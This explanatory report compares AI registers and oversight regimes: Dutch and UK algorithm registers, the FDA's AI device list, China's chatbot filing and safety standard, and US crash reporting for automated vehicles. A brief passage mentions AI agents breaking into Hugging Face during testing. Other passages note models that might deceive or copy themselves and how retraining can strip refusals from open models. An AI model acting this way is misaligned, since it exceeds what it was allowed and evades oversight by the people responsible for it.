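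Members of parliament complained repeatedly about slow progress, and ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to another letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen. The infrastructure ministry set an easier target for impactful algorithms, asking each part of the ministry to publish at least one in 2025 and the rest by 2026, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen.

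The best outside check on the register's completeness is an October 2024 survey of central government by the Netherlands Court of Audit. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5 per cent were in the register. The survey relied on self-reporting, so the true share may have been lower. The register has grown a great deal since then, so the share is probably higher now.

In 2022, the same auditors examined nine government algorithms in detail and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. The problems included weak control over access to data and a lack of checks for bias. An official can fill in a register entry correctly without having checked the algorithm for bias.

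Britain's register grew more slowly at first. The government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes it as a template with a plain summary for the public and a second tier of detail for experts. In August 2024 the register had nine records. By then the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had identified more than 55 automated tools in the public sector. The charity's list covered more kinds of public body than the government's mandatory scheme, but the gap was still embarrassing. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025.

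By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. It reports that the government met its target of publishing records for all the relevant tools it had identified in departments as of March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, even though reporting is mandatory for many of them. It also covered only tools that officials had identified, so a department could meet it even if it had overlooked a tool.

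The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance also allows officials to withhold information where publication could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game the system. These exceptions are reasonable, but any detailed account of how well a product works usually affects its supplier's commercial interests.

### What the FDA reviews

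The FDA's list had more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, most of them for reading medical images. The FDA has authorised each one for sale in the United States, and the amount of evidence behind the authorisation depends on the route the manufacturer took.

Most devices on the US list went through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Reviewers compare the intended use and technology of the two devices and examine test results, software documentation and labelling. They do not always ask for a new study in patients. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

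On all three routes, the manufacturer normally runs the tests. But FDA reviewers can ask for more data and refuse authorisation if they don't get it, and lying to them is a federal crime. An FDA entry therefore carries much more weight than an entry in the EU database will. The FDA still mainly reviews the company's evidence rather than testing the product itself.

The list is also incomplete, as the FDA acknowledges. Staff compile it largely by looking for AI-related terms in public documents, so they can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. The list also excludes health software that does not legally count as a medical device.

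### What studies of the devices found

*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public evidence for 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Wu and colleagues found the devices in FDA approval documents before the agency first published its list. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began and cannot show how doctors will behave when they work with the software. The summaries for 59 devices gave no sample size, and only 17 summaries mentioned considering how well the device worked for different demographic groups.

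A larger study, *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024), looked at 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43 per cent). It found that 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

These studies measured only what the public can see. The FDA may have received better evidence in confidential submissions, so a sparse public summary does not prove that the agency reviewed little evidence. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device cannot see those submissions, so it has to trust the FDA's judgement or ask the manufacturer.

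Reports of problems after launch are even harder to interpret. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route to a total of 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five products, including a blood-glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes.

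Most of the devices therefore had no reports. They may have been safe, or their failures may have gone unreported. If image-reading software misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and nobody may realise for a year. Even then, the hospital may treat it as the doctor's mistake. Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system is better suited to devices that break than to software whose accuracy falls with new kinds of patient or equipment. The reports also don't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

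Safety reports about AI medical devices often don't contain enough information to tell whether AI contributed to the problem. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 of these reports and judged that AI might have contributed in 108, but they couldn't tell in another 148.

Recalls provide firmer evidence, because a recall means somebody confirmed a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them had 182 recalls in total. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The FDA's review evidently misses some faults, but a review that caught them all would keep useful devices off the market for a long time.

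### Two entries, and what a reader can check

The Dutch health inspectorate has an entry in the Algorithm Register for a system that helps it decide which new care providers need attention first. Providers fill in a form when they register, and the system uses a decision tree, which is a set of fixed rules. The entry lists the system as in use and "impactful", records a data-protection impact assessment, and gives the date of the last change as 16 April 2026.

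A care provider can learn from this that the inspectorate uses such a tool and that it follows written rules. The provider could then ask to see the rules or the assessment. The entry's summary gives no evidence that the tool picks out the right providers. To find out, someone would have to inspect a random sample of low-ranked providers as well as the high-ranked ones, because visiting only the high-ranked ones would not show what the tool missed.

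The FDA's entry for IDx-DR, which it authorised through the De Novo route in April 2018, leads to much better evidence. The software examines photographs of the eye for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist. The list gives only basic details such as the date, company and submission number, but readers can use the number to find the FDA's public summary of the evidence.

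The manufacturer had enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Among the 819 with analysable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87 per cent) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90 per cent). An independent centre at the University of Wisconsin judged who had the disease.

A clinic can use those numbers to estimate how many of the software's alarms would be false. In the trial, 24 per cent of patients had the disease, and 73 per cent of the alarms were correct. If only 10 per cent of the clinic's own patients had the disease, about half of the alarms would be false, even if the software were equally accurate. The manager could then decide whether local eye specialists had time for the extra referrals. The entry cannot show how the software performs with that clinic's camera and patients, or whether staff follow up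 the alarms.

Most devices on the list did not have a prospective trial like IDx-DR's. But IDx-DR shows how useful a register can be when an entry leads to a defined claim, a sample size and a result that someone outside the company has reviewed.

### Are registers worth having?

The FDA's list has made research on AI devices easier. Wu and colleagues had to compile their own set of products, while later researchers could start from the list and calculate what share lacked published evidence. The Dutch auditors and the Public Law Project instead compared registers with what they had found elsewhere. Even a poor register allows such comparisons, and officials can be embarrassed into filling its gaps, as seems to have happened in Britain.

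Omission is the hardest fault to deal with because nobody has a reason to look for a system that isn't registered. Governments could reduce the problem for their own algorithms by not paying suppliers until their products are registered. That would cover new purchases, but not tools that civil servants build themselves. For private products, an authority could search job sites and app stores for AI tools and check them against the EU database. This would cost little compared with testing the tools.

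Vague entries are easier to fix. The EU could add fields to its form for the main accuracy figure, the number of test cases and the name of whoever ran the test. Providers of high-risk systems must already measure accuracy, so the extra work would be small. A false figure would also be easier to disprove than a phrase such as "supports better hiring".

Entries also go out of date. The EU requires providers to keep theirs current, and the Dutch register shows when an entry was last changed, but a recent date may mean only that an official corrected a typing error. On the FDA's list, an entry describes the device at the time of authorisation. Some manufacturers have an agreed plan that lets them make specified updates without another review, so the version in a hospital may differ from the one in the original summary. Register operators could require owners to confirm each entry once a year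 and state which version it describes, and could mark unconfirmed entries with a warning.

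## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

In China, a company cannot open a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has accepted its filing. Officials can try the chatbot first, and they mostly look for answers that the Communist Party wants to keep off the internet. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company will be able to sell hiring software even if no official has read its register entry.

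### Who has to file

The first filing duty, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which select, rank or filter what people see in a news feed, online shop or search engine. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly meaning that it could sway people or get them to act together. Rules from January 2023 extended the duty to AI-made images, video and voices. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, extended it to chatbots and other generative services for the public.

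The rules don't define those two properties. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that in practice the duty applies to all AI services open to the public in China, including foreign ones.

Under the 2022 rules, a chatbot provider has the same filing duty as the owner of a news feed. Both have ten working days after starting a service to file, so the drafters seem to have had a simple registration in mind. But the CAC added a second, much tougher procedure for public generative AI. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous analyst, pieced it together for the newsletter ChinaTalk from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024 (*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). One of the lawyers explained, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

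| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation and generative algorithms, including some sold only to businesses | Generative AI services for the public | Apps that call a model another company has already filed |
| Where | The CAC's online portal | Provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | Local CAC office |
| What the company submits | Company papers, details of the algorithm and product, a security self-assessment | Also a service agreement, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions | A shorter application |
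| Do officials test it? | Largely a formality | Yes, sometimes in several rounds | No substantive approval beforehand |

The company must also name a person responsible for the algorithm, provide proof that the person works there, and report how many people use the product each month.

### From application to launch

A company with a new chatbot typically completes the algorithm filing first. It then sends the large-model documents to the provincial CAC office and creates test accounts so that officials can use the chatbot before the public does. If the officials dislike its answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again. Once the national CAC accepts the filing, the company gets a filing number and can launch the chatbot. Some app stores ask for this number before listing an app.

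The company must report changes to its filed information within ten working days. It must also have a procedure for repeating its own safety assessment after an important update, though the rules are not entirely clear about which updates are important.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many firms merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that officials run the process like a licensing regime, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing and app registration, but Sheehan is right about new public chatbots. If officials can keep a chatbot offline until it gives answers they like, calling the procedure a filing makes little practical difference.

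### The security standard that applies in 2026

The Interim Measures are vague about what makes a chatbot safe. The numerical criteria are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is the version that applies in 2026. Much of the English-language commentary describes its predecessors, a technical document from February 2024 and a draft standard from May 2024. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped write the final text. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filing.

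An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

A company works through the standard roughly as follows.

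1. **Choose data sources.** The company samples each source before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not use the source. It samples again after collection.
2. **Filter the training data.** People then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent.
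3. **Build a keyword list.** The list needs at least 10,000 entries and a weekly update. It must include at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination.
4. **Write test questions.** The company needs at least 2,000, updated monthly and covering all 31 risks. Each political or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20.
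5. **Test the answers.** People judge the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software does the same. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
6. **Test the refusals.** The company puts at least 300 questions to the model that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

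The second set of questions in the refusal test must cover China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China. Western safety tests would also benefit from checking for unnecessary refusals, since a model can be safe by refusing everything but would then be useless.

The 90 per cent pass mark is stricter than it looks because it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has removed bad answers. Its bigger weakness is that it is an average. The required 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism make up 2.5 per cent of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail all of them and still pass easily. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this.

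The questions can also be tame. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a companion article by Bit Wise on the May 2024 draft, points out that the tests do not require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. Under the final standard, companies are to watch for malicious inputs and look for hidden backdoors, but the test of the model's answers is still a set of questions with a pass mark.

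### What the company tests and what officials test

The company runs all the tests in the standard itself, writing the questions, marking the answers and reporting the score. It may hire an outside agency instead, but industry insiders said in 2024 that almost no companies did. Officials receive the questions, so they can at least see whether the test was too easy.

Regulators have much less chance of catching a false claim about training data. The standard has sensible methods, such as picking 1,000 items at random from the data a company collected itself and checking for a record of each item's source. But Bit Wise cites an anonymous tech worker in Beijing who argues that a company could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. Several Chinese lawyers said the rules on tracing data were hard to enforce. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such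 detailed submissions.

Results on the officials' own tests are harder to fake, because the company doesn't choose the questions. The CAC has never published what it asks, and some lawyers said it had outsourced the testing. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often want better results than the standard requires. It advises companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. NetEase has a commercial reason to make compliance sound difficult, but its advice is consistent with the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing.

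### What the public can see

Each public listing gives the algorithm's name, category and main purpose, the company, the product and the filing number. It includes no test scores or self-assessment. The CAC publishes the entries in batches as Word documents, so readers who want to search them all must compile them first.

A product that is already online must also display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. Customers can use these details to confirm that a chatbot has been through the process, but not to check the company's claims about how well it works.

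The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists newly filed services and provides the latest count. Earlier totals appear in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered |
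|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. These figures exclude the older algorithm filings, of which Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Tencent had the most, with 33, while DeepSeek had two. DeepSeek's first filing appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company became famous abroad. Analysts, including Trivium China in *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, have noticed that the lists can help identify promising companies early.

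### Delays, refusals and removals

The CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, though some may keep trying for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45 per cent had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily turned down the rest, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

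Part of the delay may be due to a backlog. In 2024 a lawyer said the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. The faster pace since then suggests the CAC has become more efficient, less strict or both, but the published figures can't show which.

Apple's AI features for the iPhone are the best-known example of a delayed launch. They completed the filing process in July 2026, well over a year and a half after their US release. Apple will reportedly work with Alibaba and Baidu to offer them (Tate 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The filing may not explain the whole delay, because Apple also had to find those partners.

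Companies that skip the filing risk fines and the removal of their products, and in extreme cases the people responsible can face criminal charges. Some app stores have removed apps that did not comply. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a wider campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the 2,200 services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. The digest doesn't separate products that lacked a filing from those that broke other rules, but a great many AI products in China clearly launched without official testing.

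### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

The filing is a fairly good check on the claim that a chatbot avoids forbidden topics. Officials can ask the chatbot about those topics, and the company has to fix the answers before it can earn money from the public. The filing is a poor check on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control.

The February 2024 technical document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malicious software or help create biological or chemical weapons. It gave no details of how to test for these abilities. The May 2024 draft dropped the passage, and the final standard's list of 31 risks does not mention them.

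Refusal tests don't measure a model's abilities, and someone who can retrain the model may be able to remove its refusals. This kind of retraining is a particular concern in China, where many leading developers let anyone download their models. Attackers can modify these models, though The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that the developers promote open access partly as a help to security teams, who can inspect and modify the models for defensive work.

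Filing also comes too late for some risks, because the Interim Measures apply to services for the public and not to internal research and use (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). A Chinese company would not have to file anything under these rules to run an unreleased prototype like the one OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese regime covers AI output more completely than any other regime in the paper's comparison, but does not cover agents at all.

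Several recent changes could widen the system:

- In September 2025 a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework discussed loss of control and the misuse of open models. It also called for a system of AI safety assessment. The Carnegie Endowment cautions that the science of measuring such risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere.
- In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).
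- In July 2026 the authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models, covering problems such as data leaks and invented facts (Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).
- The government is also turning its principles on human control into rules for AI agents, which are meant to keep decisions with the user, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

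The filing now covers AI that runs on a phone and chatbots that behave like human companions. The standard requires on-device services to keep safety logs and update their keyword lists whenever the phone is online. These additions don't include a test for dangerous capabilities. The safety assessment system proposed in 2025 could add one if China made it a condition of filing.

### Learning or censorship?

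In a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan describes the filing system partly as a way for officials to learn. He argues that a series of narrow rules has steadily built up their expertise, and that they can reuse the algorithm registry. The CAC did reuse the same basic procedure, extending it in 17 months from news feeds to AI-made video and then to chatbots, without waiting for a general AI law, which China still does not have. Outsiders have a harder time judging how much officials have learned about the technology, because officials publish neither their tests nor their findings.

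Bit Wise concludes that the draft standard is fundamentally about political censorship. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point in its introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a companion draft on training data. It says that safety there includes protecting people from physical harm, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The final standard supports this reading, since it requires companies to have at least 1,600 keywords for political risks but none specifically for privacy or copyright.

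Both views can be right, because officials get better at whatever they practise. An official who has spent two years looking for banned opinions will not have learned to judge whether a model can design a virus, but will know how to get access to a model before launch, question it without the company's help and make the company try again.

Other governments could use those parts of the method for different purposes. A law could require a developer to give officials a working version of a model before release and again after a major update. The legislature would choose the list of risks, which could be limited to dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The tests would have to be much harder than a set of questions. Officials would need to give the model long tasks with its safeguards off, as the British and American institutes do by agreement with developers. Scores should not be averaged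 in a way that hides a failure on one serious risk.

Requiring approval before launch also gives officials a lot of power over what people can read and say. In China, outsiders can't tell whether the CAC held up a product because it was unsafe, because it was politically awkward or because officials hadn't reviewed it yet. A government that adopts this approach should publish its criteria and its refusals, with reasons, and let companies appeal to a court. It should also avoid paying companies to register. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to a million yuan for each registered algorithm, which encourages companies to file but also ties a safety procedure to the city's efforts to attract AI firms.

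## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

Unlike China's internet regulator, which can test a chatbot before its public release, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cannot test new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA looks for defects after the cars are sold. Since 2021, its Standing General Order 2021-01 has required companies to report crashes of fully or partly automated vehicles. The order is the longest-running national incident-reporting scheme written for AI systems, and one company has admitted to filing a false report under it.

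### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer and control speed, but a human driver has to watch the road at all times. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least on certain roads or in certain weather.

Only the companies that NHTSA names have to report. NHTSA served the first version of its order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list now has 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and parts suppliers. Under the current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the reporting requirement applies if the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. A company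 therefore can't leave out a crash just because its software handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
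| Only minor damage, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | No report | 15th of the next month |

The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which NHTSA defines broadly. A customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article is enough, even if the company hasn't confirmed it. First reports are therefore often incomplete, but a company cannot delay reporting until its engineers agree on what happened. By contrast, California's deadline for reporting frontier AI incidents starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

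A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets every month. It removes personal details, including the exact day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask it to withhold three other items as business secrets: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These three items would best explain why a vehicle crashed. For years Tesla marked its written accounts as confidential, so readers could learn that a Tesla had hit a cyclist but not what the software had done.

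### The 2025 amendment

As Donald Trump prepared to return to office, one of his transition teams recommended scrapping the order, according to a Reuters story cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). NHTSA kept the order but cut it back from 16 June 2025.

Companies now have five days to report the worst crashes, up from one under earlier versions of the order. They no longer have to report Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow, or most minor crashes in which another driver hit an automated vehicle. They also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is normally enough.

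Most of the amendment is sensible, but it ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had no crashes to report. A company that reported no crashes for a month in which it knew of one had made a false statement. Now, if a company files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had no crashes or didn't report them. Consumer Reports objected more generally that the amendment did little about under-reporting.

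The current version of the order lasts until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave it unchanged for now, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). In the same notice, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its approval of the reporting form for three years, since nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks valid approval. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the renewal. IIHS (2026), the insurance industry's road-safety research institute, told NHTSA that the order was the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The administration is also working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous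 Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

The scheme requires little work from companies. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the industry will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, roughly the work of ten full-time employees across more than a hundred companies.

### How many crashes there have been

The first totals came out in 2022. WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts* reports 367 crashes with Level 2 systems over about nine months, 273 of them involving Teslas. It also reports 130 crashes with automated driving systems, 62 of them involving Waymo vehicles. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) found that the total for automated driving had reached 1,493 separate crashes by June 2025.

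NHTSA now expects about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year and about 5,425 for automated driving, not counting updates. NHTSA says the Level 2 figure is consistent with what companies have been filing. The figure for automated driving is more than 14 times the yearly average for 2021 to 2025. Robotaxi fleets have grown quickly, but NHTSA made these estimates to work out the cost of paperwork, and the one for automated driving may well be too high.

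Tesla alone reported 207 Level 2 crashes in May 2026, its highest monthly total (Anderson, 2026, *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*). The total may have risen because the software got worse, more owners used it, or Tesla became better at finding its own crashes.

### Why a count can't show which system is safer

The order doesn't ask companies how far their vehicles drive. This invented example shows why that matters.

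| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 100 | 20 |
| Miles driven | 50 million | 4 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| City crashes and city miles | 55 in 5 million | 20 in 4 million |
| Crashes per million city miles | 11 | 5 |

Company B looks five times as safe as company A by number of crashes, but A looks two and a half times as safe per mile. A does nine-tenths of its driving on motorways, which have few junctions and no pedestrians, while B drives only in cities. On city streets, A crashes more than twice as often per mile as B, and the gap is too large to put down to chance (the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 8 to 14 crashes per million miles for A and 3 to 8 for B).

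Even this comparison assumes that both companies hear about all their crashes. Suppose A's cars send data to the company after every impact, while B relies on owners' reports and learns of only half its crashes. B's true rate in cities would then be 10, almost the same as A's. Level 2 systems have this problem in practice. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. When NHTSA released the first figures in 2022, it warned that they could not support comparisons of manufacturers' safety.

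Waymo has tried to fill the gap by publishing its mileage. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death. IIHS reaches a broadly similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

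Waymo's crash count is fairly trustworthy because leaving out a reportable crash would break the law. The mileage is the company's own figure, though California also collects mileage from robotaxi operators. For exaggerated mileage to explain the whole gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers, Waymo would need to have driven only about a seventh of the miles it claims. The figures for human drivers are less reliable, because people don't report every crash to the police and researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

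Tesla also publishes miles per crash for its driver assistance and compares them with the national average. Drivers have used the technology heavily on motorways, so this comparison makes it look safer than it is, just as the overall rate does for company A.

In 2026 several people asked NHTSA to change what companies report, and it declined to add mileage. It replied that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce scorecards, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. That is a fair answer for defects, because if several robotaxis drive into the same kind of gate, the software has a fault however many miles the fleet has covered. But companies also use safety comparisons to win over customers and city governments, and they already know their mileage, so reporting it each month would take very little extra work. Reports about medical devices similarly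 leave out how much the devices are used.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over, and then stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

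Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, and that day they met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other bodies. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, the staff meant to play the full video and rely on it to show what happened. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the end of the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also showed journalists footage that stopped before the car moved off again.

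Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA under the order, which was due within a day, and out of the follow-up report ten days later.

The DMV says it learned the rest from another government agency. The DMV demanded the remaining footage from Cruise, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the whole video at the first meeting, but the DMV said the footage had ended when the car first stopped.

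| Authority | What it did | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 | None |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Approved a settlement over misleading and incomplete information, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Agreed a consent order with at least two years of extra reporting, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | Agreed to defer prosecution for three years after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, November 2024 | $500,000 |

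The fines total about 2.1 million dollars, a small sum compared with the more than 10 billion dollars General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

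The case against Cruise was unusually easy to prove, because its car had filmed the crash and its staff had watched the video before they wrote the report. Even so, officials nearly missed the dragging while watching the video. They would have done better to insist on a copy before the meeting. NHTSA made Cruise report its fleet size and mileage under the consent order, so it evidently can collect those figures when it chooses to.

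### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had filed many of the late reports in a single batch. It blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

In October, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists more than a hundred possibly late reports. For each one, Tesla had to give the date it first learned of the crash and explain the delay. NHTSA also requested a history of every computer outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, and a list of any data that Tesla had still not searched for crashes. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had read about in *The Independent*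 and Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver.

Tesla sent its initial answers on the due date, 21 November 2025, with its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). The company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", partly because they describe how Tesla finds and investigates crashes. Tesla argued that competitors could copy its methods and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear the brand.

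There is no public finding yet on whether Tesla broke the order, and no announced penalty. The outcome will probably depend on when Tesla received notice of each crash. A report that arrives seven months after a crash is lawful if the company heard about the crash only that week, and Tesla's own records are the main evidence of when it heard. But the order defines notice broadly, so a customer's email from months earlier would be enough to show that a report was late.

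### Investigations that began with the reports

One of NHTSA's largest current investigations started with four crashes that Tesla had reported. In each, Full Self-Driving was on and conditions such as sun glare or dust had reduced the cameras' visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that investigators had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, the software did not detect the reduced visibility, or gave no warning until just before the impact. Tesla told investigators that an update it began developing in June 2024 might have made a difference in three of the nine.

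Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA seven months after it happened, and started work on that update the next day. NHTSA also lists one of the seven crash reports in the investigation's file as possibly late. Tesla admitted that it had not been able to identify all relevant crashes consistently from its data and labels, and NHTSA suspects that it under-reported them as a result. The order alerted officials to a possible defect, but they might have seen it earlier, and had more evidence of it, if the reports had been prompt and complete.

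NHTSA has since moved the case to the stage that typically comes before a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Shepardson and Sriram (2026). A separate investigation into traffic violations, such as running red lights, began in October 2025 and covers 2.9 million Teslas. It drew on customer complaints and media stories as well as crash reports.

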